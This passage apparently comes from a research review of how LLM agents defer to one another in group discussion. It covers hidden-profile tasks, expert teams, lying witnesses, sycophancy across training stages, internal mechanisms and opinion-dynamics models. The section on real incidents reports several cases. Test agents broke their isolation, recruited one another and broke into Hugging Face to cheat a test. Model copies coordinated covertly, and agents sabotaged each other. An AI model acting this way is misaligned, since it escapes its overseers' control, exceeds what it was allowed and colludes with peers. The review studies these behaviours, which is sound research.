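Each agent prefers Archer, so the first vote is unanimous for the worse candidate. In the earlier example of five agents, a unanimous first vote was strong evidence because the agents erred independently. Here all four votes rest on the same three facts about Archer. This case would not count toward the disagreement collapse rate, because no agent starts with the right answer.

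Discussion can correct the group's choice, but one disclosure is not enough. If k agents disclose their private facts, each of them knows 1 + k of Bell's strengths, and each agent that kept quiet knows 2 + k. After one disclosure, the speaker still prefers Archer by three strengths to two, and the others are undecided at three all. All four prefer Bell only after three disclosures. In other versions of the task, a single private fact is decisive, for example if only one agent knows that Archer lied about having a degree. That agent must realise that its fact is decisive, mention it, and get the others to act on it.

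Human groups often fail to combine facts that are spread among their members. Earlier research described in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) found that groups bring up shared facts more often than private ones, and that members tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, summarised in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups were significantly less likely to reach the right answer when the facts were spread out than when every member had them all.

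### Facts that nobody mentions

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 tasks of this kind. In one, four agents choose whether to evacuate to a hill, to a town through a tunnel, or to a city across a bridge. The shared facts make the hill look worst. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact by itself rules out the bridge, so neither agent can easily tell that its own fact matters. The agents also don't know that their information differs.

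Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for agents that had all the facts from the start. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%. On three of the tasks, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5% and GPT-4.1's from 0.8% to 23.3%, although GPT-4.1 did better than people when both had all the facts.

To find out where the groups failed, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything it knew in the first round. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so most of the lost accuracy came from facts that never reached the discussion. Agents can lack facts and go wrong even when they judge the question for themselves, so this failure is neither sycophancy nor dominance. Merely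 instructing the agents to share everything worked less well, with GPT-4.1 reaching 46.7% on three tasks.

The agents had to disclose their facts before anyone had argued for an option, so this doesn't show how a group treats a fact that one agent raises late, against a settled majority.

### Too much trust and too little

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a hidden profile test with newer models. Groups of four Claude agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property, and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model. Groups running on Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, chose the right option by majority in about 85% of episodes. Groups running on the other models did so in only 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts chose the right option nearly every time.

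Four agents voting at random would give the right option at least three votes in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. Most models therefore did about as well as random voting or worse, which is expected when the shared facts are misleading.

Anthropic compares this result to human groups, whose members either never mention their private facts or don't press them once a consensus has formed. Only the second would necessarily be a kind of deference. The published figures give just the outcome of the votes, so they don't show which of the two happened among the agents.

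A companion experiment tested the opposite error, believing others too readily. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

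An agent that distrusted everyone would disbelieve the lying scout, but it would also ignore the colleague who holds the decisive fact in a hidden profile. An agent that trusted everyone would listen to that colleague but also believe the scout. Anthropic concludes that making agents more sceptical or more trusting reduces one error and worsens the other. Hussain and Nielbo measured a similar trade-off between resisting wrong peers and accepting right ones. But Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so the trade-off is not fixed. A model that is better at telling good reports from bad ones can reduce both errors.

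### Experts and compromise

In a hidden profile, the group doesn't know who holds the important fact. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tests whether teams do better when they know who their expert is. Teams of four agents discussed a question for four rounds and then voted. On five benchmarks, each team mixed models of unequal strength, such as GPT-5, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one condition, the researchers named an expert for each question, usually a model that had answered it correctly alone.

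| Accuracy on 100 questions | Vote without discussion | Best single model | Team | Team, expert named | At least one member right alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73.0% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44.0% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

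In Pappu and colleagues' experiments, teams that did not know who their expert was scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member, which could be a different model for each question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the loss was (47.5 − 28.0) / 47.5, or 41.1%. When the expert was named, the losses shrank to between 3.7% and 24.2%, and the teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that teams lose 6.3% to 41.1% even when they know who their best member is.

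Even without a named expert, the teams came within 2 points of the best single model on every benchmark except MATH-500. They also did better than a vote without discussion on all five benchmarks, so discussion seems to have given the stronger members some extra influence.

The last column is a hard standard because it counts a lucky guess by any of the four models, but a team that always copied the named expert would have reached it. The agents couldn't check how reliable the label was, although one of the prompts described the expert's answer as "known to be correct". An agent has no obvious way to tell such a label from the random ones in Cho and colleagues' experiment.

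Three exercises designed for human teams give better evidence that teams make poor use of an expert they know about. The agents ran on two much weaker models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In one exercise, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon, and one agent receives NASA's reasoning about every item. The error is the sum of the distances between each item's place in the team's ranking and its place in NASA's. A random order would score about 75.

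The expert alone scored about 15 (lower scores are better). Its team scored 25.1 when nobody had named the expert and 25.4 when the researchers had, so naming the expert didn't help. When all four agents had NASA's reasoning, the team scored 16.2, which means discussion by itself did little harm. In earlier studies, human teams generally matched their expert once they knew who it was.

The agents tended to seek a middle position, which Pappu and colleagues call integrative compromise. In one discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater should not move up the list, because the crew would be on the Moon's sunlit side in suits that control temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points but proposed eighth place as a compromise, even though the agents had been instructed to avoid such compromises. A stricter prompt, with instructions to copy the expert's ranking unless they had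 a very strong reason not to, reduced the error from 23.2 to 16.8 in a separate run, but the expert alone still did better, at 13.6.

Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the agents' behaviour in 30 transcripts per exercise. In the Moon exercise and one about a student election, teams that compromised more had larger losses, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.69, and teams that yielded more to the expert had smaller losses. In the third exercise, about survival at sea, the correlations were not significant. These results don't settle the cause, because agents have more occasion to compromise when they start out far from the expert, and such teams would probably make larger errors anyway.

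Here the label was accurate, so deference would have helped.

Losses also grew with team size, from two to four to eight agents, in all three exercises. Simple averaging would produce this pattern because, as in the earlier example of the stubborn agent, one view among n counts for only 1/n. The average would be half of the way from the expert's view to the others' view with two agents, three quarters with four and seven eighths with eight.

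Equal weighting also protects a team from a bad member, whose view counts for only 1/n. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results hardly suffered. But they ran each condition only three times, and a ranking that puts the most useful items last is easy to recognise as bad.

### A lone specialist with too much influence

A team with a different structure can have the opposite problem. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) uses cases from sources such as aviation accident reports. An agent receives a request from a supervisor or colleague and must comply, refuse or pass the decision to a higher authority. In the team version, three specialists advise the agent that decides. One checks for breaches of policy, one for hidden harm, and one for whether the case needs oversight.

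The eight models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small ones. When one agent decided directly, it handed off 3.8% of the cases it should have settled itself. With three specialists, this share rose to 28.3%, and overall accuracy fell from 59.1% to 55.5%. In several models, a lone specialist's recommendation often outweighed those of the other two, though which recommendation prevailed this way differed between models. As in the experiments by Ko and colleagues, the agent that was right did not reliably have more influence.

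The advisers' tasks explain part of the rise. A single specialist who checked all three concerns already raised the share to about 16%. All the specialists were looking for reasons not to comply, and Sheshanarayana and Magar acknowledge that their findings may apply only to this design.

### One false witness

The harm a bad member does depends on whether another member can check its claims. For *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) wrote 120 stories in which an object is moved several times and each of five agents sees only some of the moves. In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, and then back to the pantry. Hannah sees the last two moves and Lucas sees only the last. In the honest condition, all five agents report truthfully. In the other condition, Hannah falsely claims that the turnip later went back to the bottle.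 The agents read one another's testimony, discuss it for three rounds and vote.

The groups ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5, with little or no reasoning before each answer. Yan and colleagues excluded the vote of the agent in Hannah's role and counted three of the other four votes as a majority. The true location won a majority in 72.5% of the honest runs and in 14.2% of the runs with a liar. In about half of the failed runs with a liar, a majority chose the false location, and in the rest the agents reached no conclusion.

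The liar and one other witness saw the last move. Honest agents mentioned the two witnesses' testimony about equally often, but by the final round, 70.7% of the honest agents' statements endorsed the location the liar gave and 25.4% endorsed the true one. Yan and colleagues conclude that agents adopt false testimony more readily than true testimony.

The lie about the turnip was also consistent with Lucas's report. The turnip could have reached the pantry, as Lucas said, and been moved later, so an agent that believed both witnesses should conclude that it is in the bottle. Such an agent has been persuaded by false evidence rather than deferring. Yan and colleagues also tested two other kinds of lie, about when someone had seen or reported the object. The invented extra move did the most damage, as one would expect if the agents were following the evidence.

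A liar could also mislead the group without dominating the discussion. In a test with GPT-5.5, the key witness left before the discussion began. When it had given no testimony, the other four agents found the truth in 93 of 120 stories. When it had given false testimony, they found the truth in only 37, because honest agents repeated the false claim.

This seems to conflict with the sabotage test on the Moon exercise, where one bad member did little harm. Every agent in that exercise knew something about survival and could recognise a bad ranking, whereas in these stories only one other agent had seen the last move. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) also found that false statements did more harm to teams with unequal information than irrelevant, incomplete or unclear statements did.

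### Evidence from real incidents

There is little field evidence of deference between agents. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reviews three prominent cases for the Cooperative AI Foundation. In one, hackers split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for Claude subagents, which did not have to agree on anything. In another, copies of Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories during a UK government security test. The third shows in much more detail how agents influenced one another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to exchange messages, although they were supposed to be isolated. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

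METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the messages and the agents' written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time quickly joined the attack. They recognised that it was outside their task, but they expected it to help the group cheat the test and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments, sometimes after pressure from other agents that acted as recruiters.

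One coordinating agent also showed signs of dominance. It sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, a large share for one agent among hundreds. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work from it, either directly or through other agents.

Some of this does look like deference. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that messages from peers caused models to deviate from their goal. It believes that the models' habit of improvising ways to collaborate came from training with an official collaboration tool. According to Anderson, OpenAI also thinks that training agents to work as subagents was an important reason they deferred to other agents.

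But Anderson considers it unclear how strongly the behaviour spread from agent to agent. An agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved, so these agents shared a motive before they read any messages. They also copied one another's actions rather than their beliefs, so the case does not show a group losing a right answer. It happened in a test with reduced safeguards, which OpenAI calls an outlier.

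Anderson also warns that copies of a model can fail together because they share an environment, without deferring to one another. In a harmless example from an Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their code branch the same name. Anthropic lists this under "conformity", but the agents seem to have chosen the same name because they were alike, not because they followed a majority.

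Anthropic also reports an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. Three agents received instructions to rewrite the same program in three different languages, and none knew about the others at first. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

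## Evidence from inside the model: where deference comes from

The common explanation for deference between agents is that training on human approval rewards agreement with users. Developers do this approval training after they have trained the model to predict text (pretraining) and then on examples of good replies. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) suggests that approval training rewards going along with whatever the prompt contains, and that this habit may extend to claims attributed to a group. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) points out that the evidence linking approval training to sycophancy is mostly observational.

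If the explanation is right, a base model, which has had only pretraining, should rarely give up a correct answer because peers disagree. But it might still follow them, because it only predicts text, and in ordinary writing a passage in which three people agree on an answer usually continues with that answer.

### Base models also give way

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested the prediction with scripted peers. They used up to 400 humanities questions per model, keeping only those that the model alone answered correctly with a probability above 80%. Three peers then argued for the same wrong answer, and the prompt included a statement that all three agreed. The tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B abandoned the right answer on 44% of questions when a single user insisted on the wrong one, and on 98% when the peers' messages were presented as a software tool's output. When the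 arguments were deliberately weak, the range was wider, from 10% to almost 100%.

The table compares base and tuned models, using only the questions each model could answer correctly. In the last two columns, the prompt presents the peers' messages as the model's own earlier replies.

| Gave way to three wrong peers | Base, peers in user's message | Tuned, peers in user's message | Base, as own replies | Tuned, as own replies |
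|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9% | 75.8% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.2% | 87.2% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.5% | 15.2% | 56.9% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8% | 8.3% | 92.1% | 43.2% |

On questions that both versions of a model knew, the base model gave way at least as often as the version with later training in 10 of 12 comparisons. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that the tendency to give way comes from pretraining and that later training partly reduces it. The first claim is well supported for these models, since three of the four base models gave way on more than half of the questions in both framings. The second is less certain, because a model can change its answer less often without being influenced less.

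Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the two. They measure how far a model's own answer leads the suggested one, and how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it.

A suggestion can change a model's answer only if it shifts the odds by at least as much as the model initially favoured its own answer over the suggested one. Suppose a suggestion cuts the odds in favour of the model's own answer by a factor of four. A model that starts at 8 to 1 ends at 2 to 1 and keeps its answer, while one that starts at 3 to 1 switches. Across 13 versions of five models, post-training multiplied the typical gap between a model's first and second choices by about 2 to 20. A base model that gives its answer 81% probability and a tuned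 one that gives it 99.9% would both pass Kumarappan and Mujoo's 80% filter, so some of the tuned models' apparent resistance may come from their larger initial gap, which would also make their wrong answers harder to correct.

### The dispute over training

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, using the same four base models and a fifth. They tested the models with misleading cues, such as a user's hint or a fake earlier reply. The Llama base model gave way in 11 cases and its tuned version in about 5,950. Only the Qwen base model gave way more often than its tuned version. But these are counts rather than shares, and the base models received the same prompts as the tuned ones. A base model that rarely answered correctly in that format had few right answers to lose.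 This probably explains some of the gap, but the effect would have to be extreme to explain all of it.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues partly resolve the dispute by distinguishing between deferring to a claim before answering and giving up an answer already stated. Every base model they tested moved towards a claim placed in the prompt, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger described as nearly always wrong. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to a correct answer, the base models mostly kept it. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had little confidence in and 6–52% of those they were most confident in.

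In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, peers speak before the model answers, so it doesn't test whether a model abandons an answer it has already given. In a debate, an agent has usually answered once before it reads any objection, so the later training may matter more there. Results about users may not carry over to peers, however. The tuned models in Yao, Parihar and colleagues' tests followed a user's wrong suggestion more often after stating an answer (61–100%) than before (12–52%). But in *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B gave in to three wrong peers on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when that answer was hidden.

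Other research on sycophancy toward users also suggests that training on people's preferences plays a smaller role than the common explanation claims. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training on three sycophancy benchmarks. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models were already about as sycophantic after the earlier stage, which trains them on example replies.

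Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 models through 741 saved versions. Most of the models already tended to yield to users before post-training, which then strengthened or weakened the tendency. However, some base models have already been trained on assistant-style text. In OLMo-3 7B, yielding rose sharply late in pretraining, when the developers added data containing instructions. Gupta and colleagues note that older tuned Qwen models helped filter the Qwen base model's training data and generated some of it. A base model can therefore pick up some of an assistant's habits without any approval training of its own.

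The common explanation is at best incomplete, because models can follow peers without approval training, though such training can strengthen or weaken the tendency. A direct test would follow live debates between agents through the stages of training, but no study covered here has done this.

### Finding the layers

Kumarappan and Mujoo also looked for the point inside the network at which peers change the answer. A model of this kind processes text in a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. After each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every word fragment, and the list at the last position ends up determining the next word. Activation patching swaps these numbers between two runs:

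1. Run the model on the question without peers and record the numbers at one layer.
2. Run it again with the wrong peers, and replace the numbers at that layer with the recorded ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and see how far the probability of the right answer recovers.

The peers had lowered that probability by 0.76 on average. Patching at layers 10 to 12 recovered none of this loss, while patching at layer 14 recovered 38%, at layer 16 about 87%, and at layer 18 or above almost 97%. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern in the same layers.

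High recovery is unsurprising near the top of the network, where the activations from the run without peers already contain the right answer and inserting them is nearly the same as inserting that answer. The layer at which recovery begins is more informative. A patch at layer 12 fails because later layers can still use the peers' messages and change the answer again. By layer 18, the messages have had nearly all their effect, so a patch there works. In layers 14 to 18, therefore, the peers' influence reaches the position from which the model answers.

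Within those layers, the effect ran through attention, the part of a layer that carries information from one position in the text to another. The other main part, which processes each position separately, had no detectable effect. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention units, called heads, in the base and tuned versions of the same Llama model. The strongest late heads had almost the same effect in both versions, while the strongest early heads had more than twice the effect in the tuned version. This suggests that tuning strengthened part of a mechanism that pretraining had already produced.

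Kumarappan and Mujoo argue that peers suppress the model's ordinary reasoning instead of activating a separate mechanism for sycophancy. On 50 questions, they reset the 100 internal features that peers had changed most. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 22 points, mainly from resetting features that peers had weakened, but the probability of the right answer rose by only 3.5 points. If suppressed reasoning fully explained the wrong answers, restoring it should have made the right answer more likely than this.

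### Framing and consensus

The same experiments varied how many peers were wrong and how their messages reached the model. When four peers' messages appeared in the user's turn, the model deferred on 12.8% of questions if three peers were wrong and on 80.3% if all four were. With three wrong peers, the rate rose to 60.3% when the prompt presented the messages as the model's own earlier replies and to 76.8% when it presented them as tool output. With groups of five and six peers, the model also deferred at high rates to messages in the user's turn only when all the peers were wrong, while a clear majority was enough in the other two framings.

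So where a developer puts peers' messages in the prompt can matter as much as what the peers write. But the highest rates may reflect the model staying consistent with itself rather than deferring to peers, because it reads the wrong answer in what looks like its own earlier replies.

Three anonymous arguments changed the model's answer on 35.8% of questions, and on 81.0% when the prompt added a sentence saying that all three agreed on a particular option. But that sentence was also the only one that reliably named the option's letter. Replacing it with "The correct answer is" and the letter lowered the rate to 69.8%, and the same statement with no peers gave 64.0%. Much of the apparent effect of consensus therefore came from a plain assertion just before the model had to answer. The prompt also ended with "The correct answer is (", which forced the model to name a letter immediately. Without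 that ending, the rate for four unanimous peers fell from 80.3% to 68.0%.

Replacing one of three wrong peers with one who argued for the right answer had an equally large effect. The rate fell from 75.8% to 5.3% with messages in the user's turn, from 97.8% to 24.5% with messages presented as the model's own, and from 97.8% to 44.3% with tool output. A peer who named the right answer without giving a reason produced 80–90% of the reduction. This fits the view that the model mainly responds to which answers have support. Soffer and colleagues found no average benefit from one ally, possibly because they did not require their models to be more than 80% sure of an answer beforehand.

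### Tracing a change of mind to a peer's message

*Who Convinced Whom?* examines groups of three agents that wrote their own messages and ran on Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. To trace a disagreeing peer's influence, the researchers compared the probability an agent gave to the peer's answer with the probability it gave to its own previous answer. They then stopped every later position in the text from attending to the peer's message and measured how much of the shift towards the peer's answer disappeared.

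Blocking removed all of the shift in Llama and Gemma and 80% of it in Qwen. Most of Qwen's layers pass information by another route that this method cannot block, which would explain the remaining 20%. Blocking an equally long stretch of the agent's own earlier response didn't reduce the peer's influence, so the result isn't a side effect of hiding text. When both peers disagreed with the agent and gave the same answer, the researchers blocked them together, so they could not tell which peer had influenced the agent.

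They also tested parts of the message separately. In Qwen, a peer's reasoning without its final line multiplied the odds of the peer's answer by about 3.7, and the final answer alone multiplied them by about 1.8. Reasoning had more influence here than in Kumarappan and Mujoo's results, although it usually makes the answer obvious even without the last line. In all three models, a description of the peer's track record had more effect than the title of professor.

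The timing of the change is the most revealing result. The researchers interrupted agents that were about to change their answers, after they had read the round's messages but before they had written any reasoning, and made them answer at once:

| Changed answers already settled before the agent wrote anything | After reading peers | Reflecting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
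| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two thirds of the answer changes during debate, the reasoning the agent then wrote did not produce its new answer. The study did not compare these reasons with the traced cause, so it doesn't show that they were false. An agent may also spot its mistake while reading a peer's argument, settle on the new answer, and then explain it accurately. Still, a sensible explanation in a transcript is weak evidence that the agent reasoned its way to the answer.

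Over many rounds, this influence left the groups with little independent judgement. Debate raised accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points over a vote among the agents' first answers, and unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than when the agents reflected alone. On questions where the agents had first disagreed, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection.

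### Deference or learning

Neither patching nor blocking separates deference from learning. A correct argument also affects the agent's answer through the peer's message, so both methods would undo a justified correction as readily as a mistake. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* reports 487 cases in which a GPT-4o agent switched to a peer's answer only after seeing reasons. Of these, 30% went from wrong to right, 34% from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. Patching cases of each kind would show whether they use the same layers, but even if they do, they could have different causes. Bito and colleagues have begun to look for an internal difference between normative and informational conformity but have not yet reported a result.

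Ni and Zou come closest to testing whether an agent that gives in has changed its mind. They use questions with an unstated middle step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is?" The agent first answers Madrid, and three peers then say Rome. When the agent switches to Rome, the researchers translate the numbers in selected layers into the words they most resemble and check for "Spain", which does not appear in the discussion. The right middle step ranked among the top 100 words more often than an unrelated one did, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B, 24 in Gemma-4-E4B and 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers still found the right middle step in all four models when they hid the agent's first answer.

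This suggests that some agents state the majority's answer without replacing the fact behind their own. As Ni and Zou acknowledge, it doesn't establish that the agents hold a hidden belief, because the question alone can activate the concept of Spain, and the agents' internal states also contained the middle step behind the peers' answer. Strengthening the signal for the original middle step restored the first answer only in the two Qwen models. All the models in these internal studies are far smaller than the leading ones, whose developers don't release the weights that outside researchers would need to repeat the tests.

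## Mathematical models and large populations

Researchers can describe influence mathematically using only the opinions that agents state in each round, whereas examining a language model's internals requires its weights. They can fit such a description to a recorded discussion or use it in simulations.

### Two rules for changing an opinion

The two standard rules come from research on people and treat an opinion as a number, such as a degree of agreement from −2 to 2. Under the rule that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, including its own:

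x_i(t + 1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t).

Here w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's rule, from 1990, adds a lasting pull towards the agent's own starting opinion:

x_i(t + 1) = s_i Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + (1 − s_i) x_i(1).

The number s_i is the agent's susceptibility. An agent with a susceptibility of 0 always keeps its starting opinion, and one with a susceptibility of 1 follows DeGroot's rule.

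Suppose one agent gives all its weight to itself and stays at 2. Two others start at −2, and each splits its weight equally between itself and the stubborn agent. In the last column, these two have a susceptibility of 0.8.

| Round | Stubborn agent | Other two, DeGroot | Other two, Friedkin-Johnsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
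| Eventually | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |

Under DeGroot's rule, the group reaches full consensus on the stubborn agent's opinion, even though the other two agents started at the opposite end of the scale. Under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, the stubborn agent still pulls the others past the midpoint, but some disagreement remains. Neither rule represents the agents' reasons, so the numbers would be the same if the stubborn agent had convinced the others with an excellent argument.

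### Fitting the weights to a discussion

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated these weights from conversations. Five agents spent 20 rounds discussing what kind of person "Noah" is, though they knew nothing about him. Each started with a different stance, from strongly positive to strongly negative. A separate program scored how positive each message was, and the researchers looked for the weights that best reproduced the changes in these scores.

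DeGroot's rule fitted almost perfectly when all five agents ran on DeepSeek V3, and fitted worst for Mistral Large. Average susceptibility was between 0.82 and 0.98 in all five models tested, so starting opinions had little lasting effect. But the prompt told agents to "combine others' messages with your previous opinions", which is nearly an instruction to average.

In a mixed group with one agent from each model, the fitted influence was very uneven. If the DeGroot weights applied indefinitely, Mistral Large's starting opinion would make up about 36% of the final consensus, Qwen2.5's 32% and GPT-4o mini's 7%. In a separate run, the prompt also reminded agents of their starting opinions, and the researchers fitted Friedkin and Johnsen's rule. Under those weights, the whole group would eventually settle almost exactly on Mistral Large's starting opinion, because the other agents gave almost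 no weight to their own.

Both fits make Mistral Large the most influential agent, but they differ in how far it dominated. The individual weights are even less stable. DeepSeek V3's fitted weight on Qwen2.5 was 76% in one run and zero in the other. Each fit is based on a single discussion with one set of starting stances, and when agents' opinions are close together, many different sets of weights fit almost equally well. To find out which model leads, a researcher would have to repeat the discussion many times, assigning the starting stances differently.

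### Coupling gain

Changing what an agent reads makes influence easier to establish. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026), an agent with an opinion between 0 and 100 sees a neighbour's opinion and then gives its own again. The experiment repeats this with different values for the neighbour's opinion. The coupling gain is the slope of the agent's new opinion against the neighbour's. If moving the neighbour's opinion from 40 to 60 raises the agent's answer by 5 points, the gain is 0.25.

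The gain was 0.43 for DeepSeek-v4-pro, 0.28 for Qwen3.7-max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8, and rewording the prompt hardly changed these values. But a number attributed to no one had about the same effect as a neighbour's opinion, so the gain does not measure deference to a peer. Yang interprets it as a response to evidence, but a bare number is weak evidence, and the models may instead have moved towards any number in the prompt.

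Yang also proposes a test of whether a consensus arose from the discussion or was already built into the model. The experimenter starts the same group from different average opinions and compares where it ends:

final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × p,

where p is the answer the model gives by itself and κ is the strength of its pull. If the agents only average one another's opinions, κ is 0 and the final average follows the starting one. If κ is 1, the group ends at p wherever it starts.

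When estimating what percentage of the Earth's surface is water, groups of Qwen agents ended near 71, the right answer, whether they started around 15 or 90. Claude and GPT-5.5 groups did nearly the same. DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed close to their starting average, however wrong it was. On the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups ended about 46 points below their starting average, DeepSeek groups ended 18 points below, and Gemini groups stayed where they were. On debatable subjects such as remote work, groups of these four models stayed within about a point of their starting average.

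Yang labels the averaging "real" and the built-in consensus an "artifact". Those labels suit a researcher who wants to simulate a society. For a group that is supposed to find the right answer, they should almost be reversed, because agents that average their opinions into a middling view of whether the Earth is flat are not using the knowledge in their model. However, the experimenter assigned the agents their opinions, so some may have been role-playing.

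The gain from one neighbour predicted group convergence poorly. Yang let six agents discuss in free text and measured the final spread of their opinions. Claude and GPT-5.5, which had the lowest gains, converged to a spread of 3 to 5 points. The other three models stayed 59 to 76 points apart, including DeepSeek, which had the highest gain. How far an agent moved when it faced a whole group arguing in text did predict convergence. Across 16 models, this group pull had a correlation of −0.70 with the final spread.

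DeepSeek moved towards one neighbour's number but hardly at all towards a group's arguments. This is a problem for DeGroot's rule as well as for the gain, because under that rule an agent that moves towards one neighbour must also move towards several neighbours who agree. However, the two situations differed in format as well as in the number of neighbours, and across models the evidence for a conflict with such rules was only suggestive (p = 0.07).

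### A threshold for shared bias

The averaging rules produce a gradual response, in which slightly more conformity makes slightly more agreement. Choices between separate options can behave differently. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrows an equation that physicists use for magnets, in which many small particles line up with their neighbours. Let m be the share of agents choosing option A minus the share choosing option B. Leaving out random fluctuations, it changes from round to round as

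m(t + 1) = tanh[(λ z m(t) + b) / T].

Each agent reads z peers, conforms to them with strength λ, and has a bias b towards option A. T is the noise in its choices, which Okawa controls through the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly a model chooses words. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

The critical point lies where λz/T is about 1. With a small bias of 0.05 and noise T of 1, a lone agent picks option A 52.5% of the time. A group settles at 55% when λz is 0.5, below the threshold, and at 98% when λz is 2, above it. Above the threshold, each new supporter wins over more agents than are needed to replace those who leave, so a lean that is hard to notice in a single agent becomes a near-unanimous verdict. In small groups the change is a steep rise instead of a sudden jump, because chance matters more.

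Okawa found this pattern in 11 models that chose between two meaningless letters or decided whether "Jane" or "John" should get a task. It also appeared in more practical tasks. At low temperature, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents building a share portfolio settled on American stocks within a round or two. Groups of GPT-3.5 agents comparing written answers came to favour those by GPT-3.5 and agreed less with human judges. Mixing GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3 in one group weakened the shared bias.

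Varying the temperature is an awkward way to test this equation, because temperature also affects agents that never interact. With no conformity, lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raises the lone agent's preference for option A from 52.5% to 73%, since a less random agent picks its favourite more reliably. Bias did grow after the first round in Okawa's debates, so discussion contributed to it. But the fitted conformity of the GPT models was negative, which suggests that they tended to move away from the group. If so, conformity can't explain their agreement. Running the agents without messages at each temperature would show how much of the shared bias came from discussion.

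### A thousand agents

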